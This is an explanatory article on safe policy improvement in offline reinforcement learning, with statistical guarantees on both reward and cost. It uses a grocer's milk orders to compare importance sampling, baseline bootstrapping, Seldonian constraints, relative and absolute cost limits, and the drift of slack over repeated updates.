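# Safe policy improvement with guarantees on both reward and cost

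## Learning a better policy from recorded decisions

Safe policy improvement is the task of computing a new decision rule from records of past decisions, with a statistical guarantee that the new rule does at least as well as the one already in use. The user chooses a small probability, such as 5 percent, and the method returns a worse rule with at most that probability. Researchers first studied the task for a single quantity, such as revenue. Real decisions usually involve one quantity to increase and another to keep low, so the guarantee must hold for both at once. Safe policy improvement is part of offline reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from a fixed set of records.

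### States, actions, rewards and costs

A grocer orders milk every evening. The *state* is everything relevant to her decision: how many crates are in the cold room, how old they are and what day of the week it is. The *action* is the number of crates she orders. The *reward* is the money from the next day's sales, and the *cost* is the number of litres that go sour. The next evening there is a new state, and she orders again. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. The standard mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the probability of each next state. It assumes that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action.

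The *return* of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less: a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay, so that

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

With γ = 0.9, steady takings of 100 euros a day give a return of 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000 euros. The factor 1/(1 − γ), here ten days, is called the *horizon* and is a rough measure of how far ahead rewards matter to the choice of policy. The same formula gives a return for the cost, which here is spoiled milk. In *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) write costs as negative rewards, so higher values are always better.

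The records form a *dataset* of *trajectories*, each listing states, actions, rewards and costs in the order they occurred. The *baseline policy* is the existing rule, which the new policy must not do worse than. Usually it is also the *behavior policy*, the rule that produced the data. The grocer and most doctors may never have written their rules down. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) estimate such a rule from how often each action followed each state in the records. They prove that a guarantee against the true baseline still holds, but with a somewhat larger tolerated loss and failure probability.

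An older way to deal with costs is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which maximises one reward while putting a fixed limit on the return of each cost, such as no more than 20 litres of spoiled milk. Satija and colleagues think its main weakness is the assumption that somebody knows the right limits beforehand. The grocer may not know whether 20 litres is achievable or far too lax. Using the baseline as the yardstick is appealing because she does have records of what she wastes now.

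The grocer could probably try a new policy for a month, since a bad month would only waste some milk. But in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note that collecting new data is expensive in robotics, education and healthcare, and can be dangerous in healthcare and driving. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, add the problem of delay. In crop management or clinical tests, the outcome of a treatment may take years to appear. Software that runs on many separate devices is hard to patch quickly, so a bad update can do harm for a long time.

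### Two ways to estimate a return from old data

Without a trial, the organisation needs to estimate one policy's return from data that another policy produced. This is called an *off-policy estimate*, and there are two basic ways to get one.

*Importance sampling* reweights the recorded trajectories. If the new policy would have been three times as likely as the old one to choose the recorded actions, the trajectory counts three times. In symbols, the weight is

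$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

and the estimate is the average of weight times observed return. The method needs no model of the customers, because their behavior has the same probability under both policies and cancels out of the ratio. The estimate is also right on average over possible datasets, provided that the old policy sometimes takes every action that the new one takes.

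The variance of the weight grows exponentially with the horizon, which Simão and colleagues cite as the well-known drawback of the approach. Suppose the grocer orders three crates with probability 0.2 and two with probability 0.8, whatever the state, and the new policy has probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Each three-crate day then multiplies the weight by 3, and each two-crate day halves it. A week of three-crate orders gets a weight of 2,187 but occurs only about once in 78,000 weeks. Over T days the average weight is exactly 1 and its variance is 2^T − 1, which is 127 for a week and more than a billion for thirty days. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) finds a related problem with weighting individual recorded steps to imitate only the safe part of a mixed dataset. It uses a corridor example to show that the range of weights has to grow with the horizon, however much safe data the dataset contains.

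The other way is to build an *estimated model* of the environment from observed frequencies and compute the new policy's return inside it. If N(s, a) is the number of times that action a follows state s in the data, and N(s, a, s′) the number of times that this led to state s′, then the estimated transition probability is

$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{N(s, a, s')}{N(s, a)},$$

and the estimated reward is the average of the rewards observed for that pair. A long horizon does less damage here. Laroche and colleagues derive a guarantee for their model-based method whose tolerated loss grows only linearly with the horizon, if the largest possible return stays fixed. In exchange, the counts have to mean something, which in the basic version requires a finite list of states that recur. Importance sampling has no such requirement.

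### Why the best-looking policy is often a bad one

Ordinary planning in the estimated model treats a frequency based on one observation the same as a frequency based on a thousand. If the grocer ordered three crates on a Sunday only once, and a school fête happened to buy them all, the model assigns probability 1 to selling out whenever the grocer orders three crates on a Sunday in the same state.

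Laroche and colleagues call such artefacts "chimaeras" and measured their effects in a small test environment. It was a five-by-five grid with 25 states and four actions, where a move goes in the intended direction 75 percent of the time. The baseline policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 datasets and each time used an ordinary method to find the best policy in the estimated model. On average the resulting policy beat the baseline, but fairly often it was catastrophic, at times even with very large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they occurred only once or twice in the whole dataset. When the team collected the data with uniformly random actions instead, the ordinary method became safe at 100 trajectories. The baseline's data had lacked *coverage*, the extent to which data contain the states and actions that a new policy would reach.

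Noisy estimates for rare actions are a bigger problem when they influence which policy is chosen, because maximisation favours overestimates. Suppose twenty policies all have a true return of 100, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will be about 119 on average. An optimiser would choose the policy with that estimate, overstating its return by about 19 on average.

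Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, turned this effect, often called the optimizer's curse, into a general bound. Let f be the true value of each option, f̂ its estimate, x* the truly best option and x̂ the option with the highest estimate. Then

$$f(x^*) - f(\hat{x}) \;\le\; \inf_x \Big( [f(x^*) - f(x)] + [f(x) - \hat{f}(x)] \Big) + \sup_x \big( \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \big).$$

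The first term is small if at least one good option has an estimate that is not much too low, but the second is small only if no option has an estimate that is much too high. Underestimates are therefore mostly harmless, while a single large overestimate can lead to a bad choice. So an ordinary method may need data informative about every policy, including the terrible ones, before anyone can guarantee the quality of its output. Even virtually unlimited data from a near-perfect policy would not be enough, because the other policies would remain as uncertain as before.

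Buckman and colleagues also argue that real problems tend to be close to this worst case. They reason that bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and most policies have little data behind them, so a badly overestimated policy is probably a bad one. This is a plausibility argument, but the grid experiment fits it. The effect does not depend on neural networks, since it appears even when the method stores every value exactly in a table, but networks make it worse. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) explains that the usual training rule evaluates actions that are absent from the data and takes the maximum over them, and the learned policy then exploits the resulting overestimates.

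The same error can also affect the estimate of cost. Some policies appear to stay within the grocer's present level of waste only because the data understate their waste, and an optimiser that maximises takings can easily choose one of them.

### What a one-sided confidence bound says

Most papers in this literature judge policies by what the data can support, not by their estimates alone. A *one-sided lower confidence bound* is a number L, computed from the data, such that the true return is at least L with probability at least 1 − δ. The true return may exceed L by any amount. For a cost written as a positive quantity, an upper bound is the useful one. The probability refers to randomness in the dataset. If the grocer could relive the same period many times and recompute the bound from each set of records, the bound would be wrong in at most a fraction δ of the cases.

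The simplest such bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent observations between 0 and 1 with average X̄,

$$L = \bar{X} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 observed weeks, an average of 0.62 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.039 and L is about 0.58. But the margin scales with the range of the observations, and importance weights greatly widen that range. With weights of up to 2,187, as in the grocer's week, the margin becomes about 85, even though the return cannot exceed 1.

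*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) compares three ways around this. The first caps large weighted returns at a chosen value, then applies a sharper inequality. Capping can only lower the average, so the lower bound stays valid. This method makes no false assumptions, but its bound tends to be far too cautious. The other two, Student's t-test and a resampling method called the bootstrap, give tighter bounds but rely on approximations that can fail on small samples. In a simulation with skewed data and an allowed error rate of 5 percent, the capped bound was never wrong in 100,000 trials. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5 percent at every sample size from 20 to 2,000, while the t-test's started below 5 percent and approached it as the samples grew.

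This kind of bound is valid for a policy chosen without looking at the same records, so some methods hold back part of the data for a final test. It also depends on the future resembling the past. Thomas and colleagues warn that the stated probability is only approximate if customers' habits drift, and they mention that companies commonly retrain advertising policies every day because of such drift.

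The natural way to compare a new policy with the baseline is to bound the difference between their returns. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) does this for one-off decisions. Its method adopts a new policy only if the lower bound on the improvement is high enough, and uses the baseline wherever the learned rule abstains. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the method kept the error rate at or below 5 percent.

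### Origins of the methods

This line of work began with importance sampling. In his dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) presented computing a high-confidence bound from historical data as a new problem. The same year, he, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh published an algorithm that uses such bounds. The user sets a lowest acceptable return and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm outputs either a policy or the message "No Solution Found". At least with the strictest of the three bounds, the probability that it outputs a policy below the acceptable return is at most δ. They tested it on two standard toy problems and on digital marketing data from a large company, and acknowledged that it tends to need more data than ordinary methods.

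Other researchers used a model estimated from the data. In 2016, Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow sought the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the baseline across all models compatible with the data, and proved that finding it is computationally intractable in general. Laroche and colleagues then proposed a much simpler method, *baseline bootstrapping*, in a paper that first circulated in 2017 and appeared at a conference in 2019. It keeps the baseline's action probabilities wherever there is too little data and optimises the rest. Microsoft's *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, a project page on this family of algorithms, also lists a softer variant that permits change in proportion to the evidence. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents baseline bootstrapping as the practical alternative to methods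 that need a substantial amount of data for every state and action.

Both lines guarded a single return. The step to arbitrary harms came with the *Seldonian* framework, which takes its name from a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, set it out in a preprint, and the journal *Science* published the developed version in 2019. The user supplies a function g that is positive when a solution behaves undesirably, and the designer has to build an algorithm a that satisfies

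$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where D is the dataset and a(D) the solution computed from it. The requirement applies to the algorithm, so the person who uses it need not know which policies are dangerous. If g is the amount by which a new policy raises some harm above the baseline's level, the condition rules out an increase, except with probability δ. The 2015 method and baseline bootstrapping become special cases in which the only undesirable outcome is a drop in the main reward.

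Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues tested the framework on insulin doses before meals, using a detailed simulator of human metabolism, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*). The constraint was that low blood sugar must not become more common. A standard algorithm often returned policies that made it more common, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm did so in none of 200 trials, and could safely improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data.

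Such an algorithm must be allowed to return no policy. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a plain-language account by the same group, gives two reasons: the user may have asked for something impossible, or for a very high probability with very little data. It also explains that nobody asks for certainty because the algorithm could then never return a policy. "No solution found" does not mean that the baseline is good. The grocer who gets this result keeps ordering as before, and may get a different result after another year of records.

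The two lines of work came together in 2021, when Thomas and Laroche joined Harsh Satija and Joelle Pineau to extend baseline bootstrapping to several rewards and costs. The user weights each objective by importance, and the algorithm maximises the weighted sum while requiring that the new policy be no worse than the baseline on any objective, up to a stated tolerance. By design, the baseline always satisfies this condition, so the optimisation problem always has a solution, though sometimes the only one is the policy already in use. Satija and colleagues also adapted the 2015 importance-sampling approach to several objectives.

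## What it means to be no worse on every objective

### The joint guarantee

Satija and colleagues put their requirement on a new policy into one line:

$$\Pr\big(\forall k \in \{1,\dots,d\}:\; J_k(\pi) - J_k(\pi_b) > -\zeta \;\big|\; D\big) > 1 - \delta.$$

Here π is the new policy, π_b the baseline and D the dataset. There are d objectives, numbered by k, and J_k(π) is the return of π for objective k in the real environment rather than the estimated model. Costs again count as negative rewards. The *slack* ζ (zeta) is the loss relative to the baseline that the guarantee allows, and δ is the failure probability. The grocer has two objectives, takings and spoiled milk. With ζ = 5 and δ = 0.05, the line means that, with probability above 95 percent, her takings fall by less than 5 euros and her spoiled milk rises by less than 5 litres, both as discounted totals.

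The same ζ applies to objectives measured in different units, such as euros and litres, so the user must first put them on comparable scales. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by setting a separate tolerance for each outcome, as a share of the baseline's value. With a tolerance of 2 percent on an outcome, the new policy must achieve at least 98 percent of the baseline's value. The paper studies one-off decisions, such as which customers to text when a company wants to keep more customers without greatly increasing its messaging costs.

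The words "for all k" (∀k) stand inside the probability, so a large enough drop on a single objective counts as a failure of the whole guarantee. The general Seldonian form is looser, because there each constraint has its own failure probability. Two constraints at 5 percent each could fail, one or the other, in up to 10 percent of cases. Thomas and colleagues note that a user who wants both to hold together can merge them into one function, which equals 0 if both hold and 1 otherwise. (Giving each constraint a smaller share of δ also works.)

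The name "safe policy improvement" slightly overstates the guarantee. A policy that is slightly worse than the baseline on every objective can satisfy the condition, and *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes ζ as an "admissible performance loss". The condition also sets no absolute level of safety. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* criticises baseline bootstrapping for assuming that the baseline is safe. A grocer who now throws away half her milk may go on doing so, whereas a fixed cost limit would rule that out. Each J_k is also an average, so it can hide harm to some of the people affected.

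### Random environments or random datasets

The bar before D means that the dataset is fixed at the one the organisation actually has, and the probability is over possible environments. The user starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over those environments, and updates it with the dataset. On this *Bayesian* reading, the updated probability that the grocer's new policy is worse by ζ or more is less than 5 percent.

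The *frequentist* reading swaps the two, as Petrik and Russell explain in *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019). There is one true environment, which nobody knows, and the dataset varies. If a(D) is the policy that the method computes from D, the guarantee becomes

$$\Pr_{D}\big(\forall k:\; J_k(a(D)) - J_k(\pi_b) > -\zeta\big) > 1 - \delta.$$

The Seldonian condition uses the same kind of probability. Thomas and colleagues insist on it because they think a particular policy is either safe or not, so it makes no sense to ask how probable it is that the policy is safe.

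Frequentist guarantees don't require a defensible prior, as Bayesian ones do, but they may need far more data to be useful. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, computed guaranteed minimum returns of both kinds on five test problems, with a failure probability of 5 percent. When the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, the Bayesian guarantee from one variant of their method was 12 percent below the best return that the average model predicted, and the frequentist guarantee was 77 percent below that return. Neither guarantee was very useful on an inventory problem, the closest of the five to the grocer's, where the shortfalls were 90 percent for the Bayesian guarantee and 99 percent for the frequentist one.

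Satija and colleagues state their guarantee in the Bayesian form, but their proof uses no prior. It bounds the errors of the estimated model with Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to random data from a fixed environment. Petrik and Russell use nearly the same bound and write it explicitly as a probability over datasets. Laroche and colleagues describe the bounds of baseline bootstrapping as Bayesian and those of importance sampling as frequentist, and Satija and colleagues repeat this, although the Bayesian label fits their problem statement better than their proof.

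The frequentist and Bayesian readings agree only on average. Suppose a method fails on at most 5 percent of datasets in every possible environment. Then, for any prior, the Bayesian probability of failure, averaged over datasets, is also at most 5 percent. The probability for the one dataset the grocer has could be much higher.

### Weighted sums, Pareto optimality and constraints on estimates

Other conditions sound similar to the joint guarantee but allow different policies. The table compares five rules the grocer might follow, with invented figures for their true returns.

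| Ordering rule | Takings (€) | Spoiled milk (litres) | Takings minus €1 per litre spoiled | Pareto-optimal among the five | No worse than baseline on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,000 | 20 | 980 | no | yes |
| Order far more | 1,070 | 45 | 1,025 | yes | no |
| Order nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| Trim Mondays | 1,010 | 18 | 992 | no | yes |
| Adjust every weekday | 1,030 | 15 | 1,015 | yes | yes |

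An obvious shortcut is to combine the objectives into a weighted sum and guarantee only that the sum does not fall. Satija and colleagues give a short counterexample. With weights λ₀ and λ₁, such a guarantee amounts to

$$\lambda_0\,[J_0(\pi) - J_0(\pi_b)] + \lambda_1\,[J_1(\pi) - J_1(\pi_b)] \ge 0.$$

In a weighted sum, a large enough first difference can outweigh any negative second difference. For example, "Order far more" has the highest weighted sum in the table, but it more than doubles the waste.

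The grocer could put a higher price on spoiled milk. That price would have to exceed 2.80 euros per litre before "Order far more" scored below the baseline, but she could only calculate this threshold if she already knew the true returns. Thomas and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a program that predicts job applicants' aptitude and is penalised for predictions that favour one group. A penalty weight of about 4.9 kept the average bias at the intended level. Halving the weight left clearly more bias, and doubling it made the predictions needlessly inaccurate. They found the right weight using far more data than a user would have. They argue that a tolerance is easier to choose than a weight because it is in units the user understands.

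If the weights only help to choose among policies that meet the joint guarantee, as in the method of Satija and colleagues, badly chosen weights may leave the grocer with a smaller improvement, but they can't raise takings by increasing waste beyond the slack.

A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. "Order nothing" is Pareto-optimal because no rule wastes less, even though it would close the shop. "Trim Mondays" is a safe change but is not Pareto-optimal, because adjusting every weekday does better on both objectives. Pareto optimality compares a policy with every possible alternative, while the joint guarantee compares it with only one. Satija and colleagues do not claim that their policies are optimal, and they doubt that anyone could support such a claim from a fixed dataset without unrealistic assumptions.

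A new policy can also look no worse on every objective in the estimated model and still be worse in reality, because the estimates can be wrong. Satija and colleagues tested this on 100 random ten-by-ten grids, where the agent had to reach a goal quickly and stay out of pits. A method that maximised the weighted sum often did worse than the baseline on at least one of the two objectives, at every dataset size from 10 to 2,000 trajectories. When they also required the policy to be no worse on each estimated objective, the failure rate was still high with few trajectories but fell as the data grew. More data makes the estimates more accurate, but it doesn't help if the true weighted sum favours a policy that is worse on one objective.

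### The baseline always passes

The baseline always meets the joint guarantee because it differs from itself by zero on every objective, provided that the inequality is "at least" rather than "greater than" when the slack is zero. A method that ignores the data and always returns the baseline therefore never violates the guarantee. Thomas and colleagues make the same point about an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found", which is safe but useless.

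A method should therefore be judged by how often it returns a new policy and how much better that policy is, as well as by its failure rate. Satija and colleagues report the average improvement in the weighted return alongside the failure rate. They also added more kinds of pits to their grids, each with its own cost. With up to 17 objectives, their bootstrapping method could still improve on the baseline at some settings while keeping failures below the limit. With more than 17, both their methods became very conservative and tended to return the baseline.

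Cho and colleagues measure how often a method finds a policy that it can certify, which they call the detection rate. This rate matters because digital experiments usually have small effects and a lot of noise. On real data about text messages, their approach raised the detection rate by up to 300 percent and the gains by up to 150 percent. One version of the approach has a guarantee that holds at any sample size, while the guarantee for the other holds only in the limit of large samples. The second version performs better in practice, so users have to decide how much rigour to give up for better performance.

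### Slack and non-inferiority margins

Suppose that each of 2,500 records gives one estimate of the difference in spoiled crates per day between a new policy and the baseline. The differences average −0.01, so the new policy seems to waste slightly less. Their standard deviation is 0.4. The standard error is 0.4/√2,500 = 0.008, and the usual normal approximation gives a one-sided 95 percent upper bound of

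$$-0.01 + 1.645 \times 0.008 \approx +0.003.$$

The data can't rule out that the new policy wastes up to 0.003 crates a day more than the old one. The new policy therefore fails the test with zero slack, even though it looks better, but passes with a slack of 0.005.

If the true difference is also −0.01, a test of this size with zero slack will approve the policy only about 35 percent of the time. A slack of 0.005 raises this to 59 percent. The grocer could also collect more records. If the average and the standard deviation stayed the same, she would need about 4,330 records to pass without slack, but only about 1,925 with it. However, the test with slack also approves some policies that are truly a little worse. A policy that wastes an extra 0.003 crates a day would pass about 8 percent of the time, and this would not count as an error because the loss is within the slack.

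Drug trials work the same way when a new drug only has to be about as good as an existing one. These *non-inferiority trials* test whether the new drug is worse by more than a fixed margin, which plays the role of ζ. The US FDA's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) covers their use as evidence that a drug works, usually when a trial designed to show superiority is not an option.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommends in its *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin* that researchers fix the margin in the trial protocol and justify it on both clinical and statistical grounds, though it offers no rule that covers every case. It makes sense to fix and justify ζ in advance too. If the grocer chose a slack of 0.005 only after seeing the bound of 0.003, she would learn very little from the test, since every policy passes at some slack. The agency also recommends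 a stricter confidence level, 97.5 percent one-sided. At that level, the upper bound in the example rises to about 0.0057, and the policy fails even with a slack of 0.005.

A non-inferiority margin can apply to harms as well as benefits. EMA's *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials*, which is to replace an older document, covers "non-inferiority of risk profiles". This is close to requiring that a new policy not raise a cost.

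Slack can also add up. If the grocer replaces her policy every year and uses the latest one as the new baseline, ten rounds with a slack of 0.005 could leave her wasting 0.05 more crates a day than at the start, even if every guarantee holds. Keeping the original policy as the baseline would prevent this, although the old records may become less and less representative of current conditions.

### How many of the returned policies are worse

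Imagine that 100 organisations each test one candidate policy with δ = 0.05 and keep their baseline if it fails. Ninety of the candidates are worse than the baseline, and each of these has a 5 percent chance of passing. Ten are better and pass half the time. On average 4.5 bad policies and 5 good ones get through, so

$$\Pr(\text{worse} \mid \text{returned}) = \frac{90 \times 0.05}{90 \times 0.05 + 10 \times 0.5} = \frac{4.5}{9.5} \approx 0.47.$$

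Almost half of the returned policies are worse than the ones they replace. Every test still meets its guarantee, because a bad candidate passes only 5 percent of the time, and only 4.5 of the 100 organisations end up with a worse policy. The frequentist guarantee limits the probability of *returning a bad policy*, and it counts the many organisations that keep their baseline as successes. A manager who has just received a new policy will probably want to know the probability that *this returned policy is bad*, which depends on how good the candidates were. If half of them had been better than the baseline, only 9 percent of the returned policies would have been bad.

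The 47 percent figure is also close to a worst case for these proportions. A candidate right at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing, and the chance falls quickly as candidates get worse. In the crate example with zero slack, a policy that truly wastes 0.01 crates a day more than the baseline passes about 0.2 percent of the time. If all ninety bad candidates were like that, and the ten good ones each saved 0.01 crates a day, only about 5 percent of the returned policies would be worse than the baseline. Most of the bad policies that pass are therefore barely worse, at least when the test has enough data.

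A Bayesian guarantee would directly limit the share of returned policies that are worse. If each organisation returned a policy only when its own data gave the policy less than a 5 percent probability of being worse, then fewer than 5 percent of the returned policies would be worse, provided the prior reflected how rare good candidates are. Read literally, the formula of Satija and colleagues describes this stronger guarantee, but their Hoeffding bounds support only the weaker one, about how often the method fails across datasets.

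## Cost limits set by the existing policy or fixed in advance

The joint guarantee compares a new policy's cost with the baseline's. An organisation could instead choose a highest acceptable cost before looking at any records, or let the cost grow by a certain percentage. If C(π) is the expected total cost of a policy π, written as a positive number such as litres of spoiled milk, the options are

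$$\begin{aligned}
\text{relative:}\quad & C(\pi) \le C(\pi_b) + \zeta\\
\text{proportional:}\quad & C(\pi) \le m\,C(\pi_b)\\
\text{absolute:}\quad & C(\pi) \le \tau
\end{aligned}$$

Here ζ is the slack, m is a multiple, and τ (tau) is a fixed amount. The table shows how much milk a new policy may waste at three shops if ζ = 2 litres, m = 1.1 and τ = 30 litres.

| Waste under the baseline (litres) | Relative limit | Proportional limit | Absolute limit |
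|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4.4 | 30 |
| 20 | 22 | 22 | 30 |
| 60 | 62 | 66 | 30 |

### What the user has to know

For a relative limit, the grocer only has to choose the slack and estimate the difference in waste between the two policies. Some errors cancel in that difference. For example, if her records miss two litres of waste under both policies, the comparison is still right.

With an absolute limit, the two missing litres count in full. She also needs a value for τ from outside the records, perhaps from a budget or a regulation. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) use fixed limits of this kind, which need not depend on the baseline's cost. The 2015 algorithm of Thomas and colleagues can enforce an absolute or a relative limit, depending on whether the user sets the minimum return to a fixed value or to the baseline's own return.

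A proportional limit caps the new policy's cost at m times the baseline's. This can be written as C(π) − m C(π_b) ≤ 0, so the usual confidence bounds still work, although any error in the baseline's estimated cost is multiplied by m. The cost must also be measured on a scale with a true zero. For example, ten percent above 4 °C is 4.4 °C, but the same calculation in Fahrenheit gives 6.2 °C.

### Where the limits disagree

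At the shop that wastes 60 litres, the baseline already breaks the absolute limit, and a policy could waste twice that limit and still meet the relative one. In current benchmarks, the baseline normally breaks the absolute limit. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested methods on 26 simulated robot and driving tasks, with fixed limits of 5 or 10 units of cost per episode. A policy that imitated the recorded behavior broke the limit on every task, and its average cost in the three groups of tasks was 7.7, 10.6 and 3.2 times the limit.

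The team's own method stayed within the limit on all 26 tasks. It raises the reward in states where it estimates that a violation is avoidable, and reduces violations elsewhere. An older method with a cost penalty had a higher average cost than plain imitation in all three groups, so on average it would have failed even a relative limit with no slack. However, the team measured these costs in 60 trial episodes per task, and a hospital or grocer working only from records could not run such trials before using a policy.

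The shop that wastes 4 litres has the opposite problem, because a new policy could waste more than seven times as much and still meet the absolute limit. The grid experiments of Satija and colleagues involve both kinds of limit. The task allowed about two steps in the pits, but the team counted a failure whenever the new policy did worse than the baseline. If the baseline spent one step in the pits, a new policy that spent 1.5 counted as a failure even though it was within the task's limit.

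Sometimes no policy that the data cover can meet τ. Either no policy at all can meet it, or one can but the records contain too little evidence for it. The grocer can't always tell which is true, and more records will help only if such a policy exists.

A baseline can be unacceptable even if no one has set a τ. Suppose the shop has been selling sour milk that makes customers ill. A relative guarantee would then certify only that the new policy makes no more people ill than before. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* describes the same problem in medicine, where showing that a treatment is no worse than the standard one means little unless good evidence supports the standard. Without such a standard, superiority trials are often preferable, according to the article. The equivalent here is to require a reduction in cost, through a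 negative slack or a multiple below 1. With m = 0.5, the new policy would have to halve the number of illnesses, and keeping the baseline would no longer satisfy the limit.

### The case for each limit

The argument for a relative limit is that the organisation already accepts the baseline's cost, and that this cost is known from the records, whereas nobody may know the right fixed limit. If both are true, the organisation can adopt a policy that costs no more without first deciding how much cost is acceptable. A developer can use the same reasoning to require that a fine-tuned language model be no more harmful than a reference model. The weak premise is that the organisation accepts the cost, since people may put up with a cost only because they have never measured it. A relative limit is also strictest for those who have been careful, since the shop that wastes 4 litres may go up to 6,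 while the careless one may go up to 62.

Supporters of an absolute limit can reply that a harm is just as bad if the previous policy caused it too. Their argument also requires that somebody can justify a value for τ, which Satija and colleagues doubt, and that there is something safe to do when no policy passes. If the answer is "no solution found" and the grocer carries on as before, a baseline that breaks τ stays in use. The limit protects people only if she can fall back on something else, such as ordering less by hand or closing the dairy counter.

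A proportional limit makes sense if the importance of an increase depends on the size of the existing cost. A chain could then use one percentage for large and small shops instead of setting a separate slack for each. But a shop that currently wastes nothing would be allowed no waste, and the most wasteful shop would get the largest allowance in litres. The larger allowance is reasonable if that shop wastes more because it sells more, but not if it is badly run.

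Limits can be combined. Drug regulators use two margins in non-inferiority trials and apply the narrower one, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*. One margin preserves a share of the existing drug's effect, typically at least half, and the other reflects the difference that is clinically acceptable. A grocer who used the lower of the relative and absolute limits would get 6, 22 and 30 litres at the three shops. This avoids the worst results of either limit alone, but more policies fail.

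### From a relative guarantee to an absolute one

Satija and colleagues explain in a short remark how methods like theirs could certify a fixed limit. Let v_t be the true return of the new policy and v_b that of the baseline, with hats for their values in the estimated model. Baseline bootstrapping guarantees, with high probability, that the true gain is at least the estimated gain minus ξ (xi), an allowance for error. The method can therefore certify a required return c only if

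$$c \;\le\; v_b + (\hat{v}_t - \hat{v}_b) - \xi.$$

The bracketed term is the estimated gain. If c is any higher, the result is "no solution found". The exact value of v_b is also unknown, but Hoeffding's inequality can bound the error in its estimate.

Costs count as negative returns here, so a limit of 18 litres means c = −18. Suppose the baseline's return is −20 in the estimated model and the new policy's is −14, with ξ = 3. If v_b were exactly −20, the right-hand side would be −20 + 6 − 3 = −17, which is above −18, so the new policy would pass. If the grocer can only be confident that v_b is at least −21.5, the right-hand side falls to −18.5 and the policy fails, although its estimated waste is 14 litres. Either bound can be wrong, so if each fails with probability 2.5 percent, the chance that at least one fails is at most 5 percent.

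Under this inequality, the estimated gain must cover the whole excess plus the error terms if the baseline breaks the limit, but it can be negative if the baseline is far below the limit. With τ = 40 litres, the grocer could certify a policy that wastes an estimated 10 litres *more* than the baseline, because −21.5 − 10 − 3 = −34.5.

### Ten updates in a row

When each new policy becomes the next baseline, both the slack and the failure probability add up. With a slack of 0.02 and δ = 0.05 per update, the cost can rise by 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 over ten updates even if every guarantee holds. The probability that at least one guarantee fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities (the *union bound*), which here is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. So after ten updates, the organisation can only say with a probability of at least one half that its cost has risen by no more than 0.2.

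Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected a misprint in the bound on the failure probability after k updates, changing it from 2δ to kδ. He noted that kδ may be too pessimistic. For ten independent updates with δ = 0.05, the bound would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40, but he left open whether this holds when the updates share training data.

If each update may cost up to m times as much as the policy it replaces, the increases compound, so ten updates with m = 1.02 allow a rise of 22 percent. An absolute limit stays the same across updates, but under either kind of limit, the probability that at least one update exceeds it grows with the number of updates.

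Drug researchers call this drift *bio-creep*. If drug B is worse than drug A by no more than a set margin, and drug C is worse than drug B by no more than that margin, C may still be clearly worse than A. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials of the older drug.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated bio-creep in diagnostic software. They tracked sensitivity, the share of ill patients that the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears. An update could be at most 0.05 worse on either measure and had to be better on at least one. The simulated manufacturer kept proposing models that were 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other,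 switching which measure got worse. Over 200 rounds, sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715 when they compared each proposal with the latest approved model, and ended at 0.779 when they compared it with the first model.

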